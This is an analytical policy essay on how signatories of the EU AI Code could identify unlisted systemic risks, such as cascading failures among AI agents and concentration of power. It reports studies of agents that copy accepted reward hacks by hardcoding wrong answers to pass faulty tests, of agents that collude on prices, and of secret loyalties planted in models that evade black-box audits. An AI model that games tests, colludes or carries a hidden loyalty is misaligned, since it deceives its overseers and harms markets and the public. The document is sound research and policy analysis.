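Errors can also build up as agents pass information along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite this had fallen below 60%.

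An invented example shows how such an error could spread. A food regulator recalls one contaminated batch of baby milk. A wholesaler's agent summarises the notice for customers but leaves out the batch number, so the recall seems to cover the whole brand. Agents at 40 supermarket chains cancel their orders. The hauliers' agents then give the empty lorries to other customers, while agents at rival manufacturers detect a surge in demand and raise prices. Every agent after the first responds sensibly to the information it has, but by the time someone reads the original notice, shops in several countries have run out of baby milk, even though most of it was safe.

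The wholesaler could have had three more agents check the summary. If each missed the omission 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they ran on the same model and always missed the same things, all three would miss it once in 10 cases.

### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how bad behaviour spreads between agents. Vaid committed in writing to the design and predictions of each of its 17 experiments before running it. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by programming in the wrong answer that the test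 required.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which software marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat might spread because other agents take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them a method that works. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. Rejection did not reliably stop the spread either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

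Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set up one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. Cheating among the rest rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

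The evidence on whether the cheating persists is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

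Vaid varied the conditions deliberately, so the experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat in this setting, but much weaker evidence about everyday work. Every task was a programming problem that agents could not pass honestly, which gave them an unusual reason to copy a cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round.

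### Errors that many models share

Agents can fail together without any contact. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this in a simulated financial market. They divided each agent's trades into a part that moves the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel out in a large market. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

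(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent and N is the number of agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model. With 100 independent agents, it would fall to about 0.0002, but the models' behaviour was correlated, so it could never fall below 0.010.

One study gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared every pair. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The result is less certain than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so were not independent.

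In the simulated market, the agents' similar behaviour moved prices towards the true value when their information was accurate. When every agent received the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders. But the commentary also included instructions to trade on the false estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the agents followed bad instructions.

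Studies of forecasting also find shared errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents using the same model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, rising to 2.2 if they use different models. Using models from several suppliers helps, but far less than the number of suppliers suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

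These figures depend heavily on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of similarity can "virtually disappear" when an analyst chooses a different baseline or different models and questions. For example, Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong models would choose the same answer a third of the time by chance, and more often if one wrong option was especially tempting. Similarly, a surprise election result makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, whether or not they share any training.

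There is also evidence that differences between agents can prevent joint failures. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the freely available model DeepSeek-R1, which set prices in a simulated market. Two agents pursuing long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 7% when one agent had less data about its rival's past prices, and to 3% when five agents competed. But three agents raised prices by 36%, so adding a competitor does not always lower prices.

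### Applying the Code's characteristics

Of the Code's contributing characteristics, these failures most clearly show cascading, since one failure sets off the next. Agents also act faster than people can check their work, and a single faulty agent or model update can affect thousands of businesses. The risk grows with a model's reach, because the more companies rely on it, the more of them fail at once. Some harms are easier to reverse than others. For example, a company can restore its software from a backup, but no one can undo a patient's missed treatment.

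Agents that handle orders, payments or prices could plausibly have a significant market impact. Whether that impact can spread along the value chain depends on how the failure spreads. A weakness in a shared model can clearly spread that way. But in the baby milk example, the error passed from a wholesaler to its trading partners, whose agents might run on other developers' models. A signatory could argue that the error spread along the supply chain for milk, not the value chain of its model.

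The evidence on specificity also differs between mechanisms. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could spread an idea through a team of six. Concern for whales, a harmless idea, spread among all the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

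| Mechanism | How it relates to capability |
|---|---|
| Shared errors | More capable models behaved more alike (Ross and colleagues) |
| Copied cheating | No clear trend: one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated (Vaid) |
| Spread of harmful ideas | More capable models tended to resist better (Papadopoulos and colleagues) |
| Price collusion | A larger and a smaller model together raised prices by 21%, about as much as two equal ones (Keppo and colleagues) |

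Only shared errors directly support specificity, and only if a risk counts as specific when it increases with model capability. Much simpler software can also fail together. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The most capable model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind today's best, so a signatory would have to check whether the trend continues in more capable models.

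A better argument for specificity may be that only capable models can work unattended for long enough to take part in a cascade. A signatory could test this by simulating the same supermarket supply chain with its newest model and with an older, downloadable one, and counting how often a planted error reaches the last company. If the older agents usually stalled before passing anything on, the risk might qualify even on the exclusive reading. But the newest model might detect the error more often, which would count against specificity.

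Failures that spread between agents fit the Code's examples of risks to critical sectors and economic security better than they fit loss of control, though a signatory might classify them under the latter. In the baby milk example, every company could have switched off its agent at any time.

### What one provider can test

A provider can at least test its own model in teams of agents. For identified risks, the Code requires tests that match how people are likely to use the model, including in products the provider plans to build it into. A company that sells software for teams of agents should therefore test more than a single agent. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during team tests.

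A business that runs all the agents in a system also has safeguards it can use. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed formats for messages between agents, checks by a different model and the ability to return to an earlier state. In the baby milk example, a required field for the batch number would have exposed the omission. These safeguards are harder to apply when agents from several organisations interact, and harder still on the open internet, where the agents may have no common rules.

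A model provider can usually buy access to its competitors' models, but it cannot see the instructions, tools and connections that other companies give their agents. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with 20 models forming 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three before anyone varies the instructions. Monitoring each part separately does not solve the problem either, according to *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which draws on 150 incidents in working systems.

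Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a "many hands" problem: responsibility for an agent is divided among several companies, and the AI Act's disclosure duties do not adequately bring it back together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that dealing with compounding failures will require measures that no single party can carry out alone. Several proposals would help companies act together:

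- **Joint simulations.** Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers test their agents together. Since developers may not want to reveal commercial secrets, governments could help to organise the tests, for instance through AI safety institutes. Smaller models could stand in for expensive ones, if researchers first confirmed that they behaved similarly.
- **Shared incident data.** In a cascade, each company's records show only its own part. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in tools for reporting incidents, and see a case for government support. The AI Office already receives serious-incident reports from different providers and could look for connections, but a cancelled milk order would hardly count as a serious incident by itself.
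- **Maps of dependence.** Public records could show which products rely on which models, much as bank supervisors measure the links between banks.
- **Correlation audits.** Ross and colleagues want regulators to measure how similarly different models behave. This is probably the easiest proposal to start with, because it needs only ordinary access to each model, but auditors would have to agree on a baseline first.

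The Code encourages some of this cooperation. In Recital (e), signatories recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure, and the possible need for agreements to share information. But the recital does not oblige any company to join a simulation or share its records with a competitor.

Joint tests would also go out of date whenever a participant changed its model. Hammond and colleagues suggest introducing model updates gradually, which would limit how many agents a new fault could reach before someone noticed it.

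## Concentration of power and the limits of assessing one model

Joint tests can show how agents fail together, but not who owns the models or how far society depends on them. Ownership and dependence both matter for "concentration of power", which Appendix 1.1 of the Code names as an example risk but does not define. The phrase could mean that a small group uses AI to seize power, that a few companies gain lasting dominance, or that people in general lose influence because institutions no longer need them. These dangers have different causes, so a company that looked for only one could easily miss the others.

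### A small group seizes power

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to obey them, officials have to carry out their orders and workers have to keep the economy running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that very advanced AI could do all this work and so remove the need for anyone's consent. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to stage such a coup, and they describe three ways in which AI could help:

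- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons and insists that these obey the head of state above all. The legal limits still exist on paper, but nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until governments and armies are using systems that secretly serve one person.
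- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military computers.

Exclusive access to AI systems could give one person an enormous workforce. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough hardware for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between one million (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13) of them at once. This range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even one million is more than the number of people in most countries' armed forces.

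One objection is that coups depend on people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of the military, argues that AI systems can contribute to a coup but cannot bring one about just by coordinating with each other, because armed units still have to comply. Whether they do depends partly on who seems to be in control and whom they expect others to support. According to the study, a consolidation of power is probably more plausible than a coup.

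This objection is convincing as long as armed forces consist of people. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with a later stage, when machines have replaced many soldiers. They acknowledged in April 2025 that AI would need abilities far beyond those it had then. Models have since come much closer in at least one relevant field, computer hacking. Davidson and colleagues also think that someone who seizes power would most plausibly have started with more modest aims, so a coup differs less from gradual consolidation than it first appears.

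### A few companies become dominant

Companies can also become too powerful without breaking any law. Very few can afford to develop the most advanced models. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) states that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from banks, investors and government agencies.

Several things could then strengthen their position. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI is better than human experts at AI research, the leading developer will improve its methods much faster than its rivals. Other businesses build products on the leaders' models and find it expensive to switch. The leaders can also spend their profits on lobbying for favourable rules, which then bring them more profit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry,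 which used its economic power for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

A financial crash could speed up this concentration of power. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) compares the AI boom to the railway boom and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, also raises concerns about the control that dominant technology companies have over the emerging market for AI agents.

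But dominance may not last when technology changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Millidge uses the example to argue that owning capital won't protect people from losing influence to AI. It also suggests that today's leading AI companies could fall behind if a rival found a better method. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular company will stay dominant, but a weaker reason to doubt that power will stay concentrated, because one small group can replace another.

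### People gradually lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without a coup or a monopoly. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. AI could gradually end that need.

People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than its competitors and may lose business to them.

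Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. AI could also take over policing and help draft laws that few people understand.

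In culture, AI already produces songs, stories and companionship. Harmful ideologies have had a natural limit, because a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI systems could sustain an ideology by themselves, that limit would disappear.

Attempts to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If the government pays benefits to people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. People might remain well off but have less and less say in decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses could price them out of land, energy or food. According to Kulveit and colleagues, all this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

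Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička finds it implausible that people would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because they notice what is happening to their society, argue about it and organise.

This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They predict that competitors who give in to the pressure will eventually displace those who resist it, but they do not measure how strong the pressure is or how much laws and protests could slow it. The objection gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely. It is not very reassuring, though, because Jedlička expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

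### Applying the Code's characteristics

The three versions do quite differently when a signatory applies the Code's nine characteristics. The judgements in this table are rough:

| Characteristic | Seizure of power | Dominant companies | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably, if it takes AI that outperforms human experts | Doubtful: money, chips and customers also matter | Doubtful: ordinary models can replace some workers |
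| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes, through harm to public security and rights | Yes, directly: fewer suppliers and higher prices | Yes on the broad reading; unclear on the narrow one |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Secret loyalty can; exclusive access hardly | Yes: many products depend on the same few models | Partly: much of the harm comes from all models together |
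| Capability-dependent | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reach-dependent | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| High velocity | Yes, once the attempt begins | Usually not, except in a crash | No |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes: each new power helps to gain the next | Yes: profits buy influence, which brings more profits | Yes: changes in the economy, government and culture reinforce each other |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes: AI could keep the new rulers in power | Yes, although authorities can sometimes break up a monopoly | Yes: people would need influence to win their influence back |
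| Asymmetric impact | Yes: one person could be enough | Yes: a few companies affect everyone | No: it results from countless ordinary decisions |

A seizure of power has the best chance of passing the specificity test, because Davidson and colleagues limit their analysis to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence through many small changes, without any single great advance in AI. A provider could cite that argument as a reason to reject this gradual loss of influence as a systemic risk. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to replace people in nearly all intellectual work, which ordinary models cannot do, so the later stages of the loss might be specific even if the early ones are not.

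Kulveit and colleagues point out that, in the gradual version, the economy might grow quickly while people lost control of it. On the narrow reading of the market condition, which counts only economic interests, a company could then look at rising output and conclude that the impact was beneficial. The broad reading also covers harm to democracy and rights, so it suits this risk much better.

Exclusive access also fits the value-chain condition badly. A risk normally grows as more businesses and customers use the model, but here the danger is that hardly anyone else can use it.

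A signatory's assessment of loss of control may not cover the gradual version, even though *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls it "gradual loss of control". For example, a town hall that can switch off its AI at any time has not lost control in the Code's sense, even if it no longer employs anyone who could do the work.

### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe explained why such harms are easy to overlook. They observed that people usually divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a system fails or someone abuses it. What they call structural risks arise earlier, because technology changes people's situation and incentives. For example, if AI helped countries locate each other's nuclear submarines, governments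 might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though no system had malfunctioned or been misused.

The dominance of a few companies and the gradual loss of influence are largely structural. A coup is closer to misuse, but it also has a structural cause if armies have already replaced the people who could have refused to take part.

Assessing one model at a time can miss a structural risk. Suppose 1,000 European town halls use AI to decide benefit claims, with five providers serving 200 each. Within a few years, almost all the caseworkers have left, and nobody at the town halls can explain or overrule a decision. Each provider then assesses how much its own model contributes to the problem. If it withdrew the model, its customers would switch to a competitor within a month. All five can therefore accurately report that their model makes almost no difference, even though AI has fundamentally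 changed how all 1,000 town halls work.

The Code partly answers this reasoning, since a model does not have to be the only cause of a systemic risk. A provider acting in good faith could therefore identify the risk, but it could do little to reduce it. If the provider limited what town halls could automate, they could switch to a competitor, and the caseworkers would still lose their jobs.

A company may also detect the harm too late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A provider that used falling wages as its warning sign would see no warning for years. By the time wages fell, businesses might depend so heavily on AI that they could not easily go back.

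Finally, the provider may benefit from the harm. A town hall that can't manage without AI is a reliable customer, and a company becoming dominant has little reason to describe its success as a systemic risk. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so the person responsible for the assessment could be the source of the danger. All signatories have some incentive to overlook unlisted risks, but the conflict of interest is unusually direct here.

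Together, these are good reasons to doubt that providers can assess structural risks alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs. Hacker and colleagues propose expanding the duty to cover collective harms, which would oblige providers to consider such effects but would not let them see what is happening at their competitors' customers.

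### Testing whether models help people take power

Some parts of the problem are nevertheless easiest to assess at the provider. One is whether a model will help someone who is trying to take power. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested this with 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and another 192 that involved no shift of power but that models might refuse for other reasons. The models refused the following shares:

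| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power, but the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| No shift of power, for comparison | 20.3% |

The models refused 13.8% of requests when users wanted to take power from one individual and 41.3% when the target was a whole society, so they still gave some help in more than half of the cases targeting a society. Individual models refused between 1.0% and 35.1% of all requests that involved power.

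The low refusal rates may not be alarming, because the requests did not specify how the user would take power and many of the aims could be legitimate. An opposition party trying to win an election, for example, is also trying to take power from someone else. The models that refused these requests most often also tended to refuse the comparison requests, so some of the difference between models reflects their general caution. But refusals of the comparison requests did not rise with the number of people affected, which suggests that the models respond to the scale of a power grab.

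Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, sent each request only once and did not measure how useful the answers were. A signatory would need a more demanding test. It could ask its model for help with clearly unlawful plans, such as cancelling an election without legal authority, and have constitutional lawyers and former officials judge whether the answers would make success more likely. Comparing the answers with an older model's would also help settle whether the risk is specific.

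### Hidden loyalties and access inside the company

A provider is also well placed to look for hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a politician in small models and found that outside tests mostly missed it, while checks of the training data did better. Outsiders rarely have access to a provider's training data, so the provider has to run these checks or let someone else do so.

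The Code already contains some of what this requires. It mentions reviewing training data for signs of tampering as a way to gather information about risks. Its security provisions cover "insider threats", and the glossary includes senior management among its examples. But employees can hardly investigate the head of their own company without outside support, so Davidson and colleagues recommend security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass, and testing by several independent groups.

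Companies can also make public commitments. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company will never use system messages, the hidden instructions it can add to a conversation, to intentionally make ChatGPT less objective. This covers one way of giving a chatbot a hidden agenda, but someone could also do so through training, which is why the checks on training data matter.

A provider also knows who can use its strongest models before anyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the company's most capable model, but Anthropic did not release it to the public. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, explains that the model could have helped attackers find previously unknown security flaws in essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model only to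 cybersecurity firms so they could fix the flaws.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have exploited the flaws itself, and credits the company with refusing that power. Limiting access was probably the safer choice, since a general release would have helped criminals. But it also left a few organisations with a capability that nobody else had, and the public had to trust them to use it well. A measure against cyber offence can therefore increase the concentration of power.

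A signatory in this position could assess both risks together. It could record who has access to the unrestricted version, how much computing power they use and for what, and whether any one person can switch off the safeguards or delete the records. For example, if two executives could run thousands of copies without being recorded, that would be a serious weakness even if neither had ever misused the model. As with automated research, the signatory cannot leave such access out of its assessment just because no customer is involved.

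### Company policies on power

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its description of how its models should behave, states that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic similarly says its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately.

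In April 2026, OpenAI warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could concentrate power in a small group of companies. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports that the company committed to resisting such concentration and making the technology widely available. The warning is useful because OpenAI is likely to benefit from that concentration. Wide availability would let more people benefit from OpenAI's models, but it does not solve the whole problem because it would also make more people dependent on the company.

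These policies work best against deliberate abuse. A company can refuse to serve a customer who wants to keep certain groups from voting. The same rule is much harder to apply to 1,000 town halls that each lawfully replace a few caseworkers with AI, although together they may do more to weaken people's influence over government.

### Looking for dependence in usage data

Providers can see how people use their models, and Anthropic has searched such data for signs that its users are losing control over their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-protecting software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Some users had Claude write romantic messages and apparently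 sent them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, but one possible reason is a change in the kind of user who gives ratings.

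Users also gave these conversations more positive ratings than average, so training on such ratings could increase dependence, much as it may have made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A provider can discover and correct this, and it is probably the study's most useful finding for the Code.

But the study provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over society. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations and did not count lost skills or reliance on AI as harmful in themselves. If a caseworker let Claude draft every decision and agreed with all of them, they would find no problem, even though the town hall might soon conclude that it no longer needed the caseworker. They describe the danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than what they measured.

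A provider could learn more by asking a sample of the organisations that use its model to work without it for a day, and recording which tasks they could still complete. If 90% of town halls could process claims without AI in one year but only 40% could two years later, the provider would have good evidence of growing dependence. It would still not know whether its competitors' customers were also becoming more dependent.

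### What assessment across companies would add

The duty to look for unlisted risks is most likely to catch the early stages of a seizure of power. A provider can test whether its model helps with unlawful plans, check for hidden loyalties and control access to its strongest models. The risks at these stages are also the easiest to connect to advanced capabilities. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about loyal AI in the armed forces, but the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A provider may have to assess the general-purpose model inside such a system, but the Act does not require anyone to assess the system itself.

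The duty is much less likely to lead providers to identify the dominance of a few companies as a risk. Each provider knows its own customers and prices, but concentration depends on the whole market. Competition authorities often measure it by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If five providers each serve 20% of 1,000 town halls, the total is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them leave the market and the other three divide up their customers equally, it rises to about 3,333. Each remaining provider would notice only that it had gained about 133 customers, and would probably not see that as a risk.

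A provider can find some signs of dependence but cannot assess the risk of a gradual loss of influence as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it across society, for example by tracking the share of economic output that comes from AI, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and who creates the most widely seen cultural works. They also suggest tracking how complex laws become, though this is a poor measure by itself because laws can become complex without AI.

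Kulveit and colleagues admit that such figures are hard to judge without an external standard. For example, nobody knows whether 30% of major business decisions would be too many for AI to make. Trends would be easier to interpret, especially alongside evidence of whether people can still overrule those decisions. The final Code does not require a risk to be assessable, so the lack of a good measure is no reason to ignore this one. Early results would still need cautious interpretation.

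Comparing many models can also reveal small shared effects. Martorell and colleagues found that, on average, the 24 models were more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse. This would make no difference in most conversations, and the developer of one model might dismiss it as a quirk. But if many widely used models share the bias, it could affect who gets help on a very large scale.

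Someone would then have to act on the results. A provider that limited its own sales would mostly help its competitors, and competition law restricts agreements between companies. Public authorities could set the same limit for everyone, for instance by requiring every town hall to keep enough caseworkers to hear appeals and to take over if the AI fails.

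## What signatories have identified so far

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter, but none appears to have publicly named a systemic risk that it found through the Code's procedure. The Code requires a public summary only in limited circumstances, so much of the evidence comes from documents that companies also use to comply with a California law. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it released its own.

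OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on 28 May 2026 and describes it as the "publicly available summary" of the Framework it maintains under the Code. Google covers its voluntary and legal commitments in one document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic has a compliance framework for legal purposes and a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The evidence on Amazon and Microsoft comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It lists Mistral among six companies that promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one.

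| Company | Public document | Process for finding unlisted risks | Unlisted risks named | Acceptance criteria for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compliance framework, December 2025 (overview updated July 2026); voluntary policy, February 2026 | Research on emerging risks, described in general terms | None, unless automated research counts | Thresholds for automated research, in the voluntary policy |
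| OpenAI | Framework summary, May 2026 | Described in general terms | None | None |
| Google | Framework, April 2026 | Continuing assessment of other areas of risk | None, unless automated AI research counts | Only for the capability levels it lists |
| xAI | Framework, June 2026 | Modelled on the Code | None | No unlisted risk for them to cover |
| Amazon | Framework assessed in 2025 | A hint that testing may reveal new risks | None reported | None reported |
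| Microsoft | Framework assessed in 2025 | No explicit process | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral | None found in the same assessment | – | – | – |

### How the companies describe their search

OpenAI draws on its own research and on feedback from academics, industry bodies, governments and the European Commission, and names only the four specified risks. It does not mention the Code's nine characteristics or its example risks, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI rejected discrimination and mental health as risks or never considered them.

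Google's description is closer to Measure 2.1. The company identifies potential risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which could be "significant or severe". It also promises to keep assessing whether other areas of risk exist. But under its rule for accepting risk, a model that reaches none of the capability levels listed in the framework "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", even if Google has identified other risks. No capability level covers gambling, for example, so if Google found that a new model encouraged it, the framework would not stop the release unless Google added one. Google has safety practices for other risks, but these are separate from the framework.

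Anthropic investigates more kinds of harm than its compliance framework covers. In an overview updated in July 2026, it lists discrimination, child safety and election integrity among the subjects it studies, but does not say whether it has judged any of them against the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The June 2026 edition of xAI's framework uses the Code's vocabulary and could cover risks beyond the Code's four. xAI sorts the behaviour it evaluates into abuse potential, "concerning propensities" and dual-use capabilities, which have both harmless and harmful uses. "Concerning propensities" could include harms that don't come from a model's skill. But xAI used the same three groups in August 2025, and they did not lead it to address sexualised images in its framework.

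In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic considered highly persuasive AI but left it out as "not yet sufficiently understood", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Two months later, the Code put harmful manipulation on its compulsory list of risks. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the compliance framework in December, but included it in the July 2026 overview. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code influenced the change.

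The May 2025 decision is also a rare public example of a company rejecting a candidate risk and giving a reason. Rejecting an unlisted risk for the same reason today would conflict with the Code's precautionary principle.

### Risks that companies already tracked

Automated AI research is the best candidate for an unlisted risk in these documents, but companies did not identify it through the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first voluntary safety policies to September 2023. By spring 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both tracking automated research, which OpenAI called "AI self-improvement". The final text of the Code was published in July 2025.

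Automated research counts as an unlisted risk only if a company considers the wider effects of faster progress as well as loss of control. Google's framework covers some of these effects. Google warns in it that automated research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". In the September 2025 edition, one threshold applied when models substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). This threshold was for acceleration itself, separate from a model's ability to escape control.

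OpenAI's May 2026 summary is narrower. Its three tiers for loss of control describe how well a model completes long projects, deceives people and avoids monitoring. They do not specify how much AI research would have to speed up for OpenAI to consider the pace itself dangerous. OpenAI still tracks self-improvement separately in its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's voluntary thresholds are arguably the broadest of the three approaches, since they cover automated research "in key domains such as AI development", which could include other sciences. But Anthropic presents the policy as its own view of best practice, so it is not evidence that the company identified a new systemic risk under the Act.

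### Severe harm is a higher bar

The companies' documents focus on severe or catastrophic harm, whereas the Act requires a "significant impact" on the Union market. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the AI Act. It defines these as risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident".

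Suppose a model gives two million people bad pension advice and each loses $600. The losses total $1.2 billion, spread across two million separate conversations. The word "including" still leaves OpenAI free to recognise such a risk. A team that searched mainly for single disasters would probably miss it, even though it could have a significant impact on the market.

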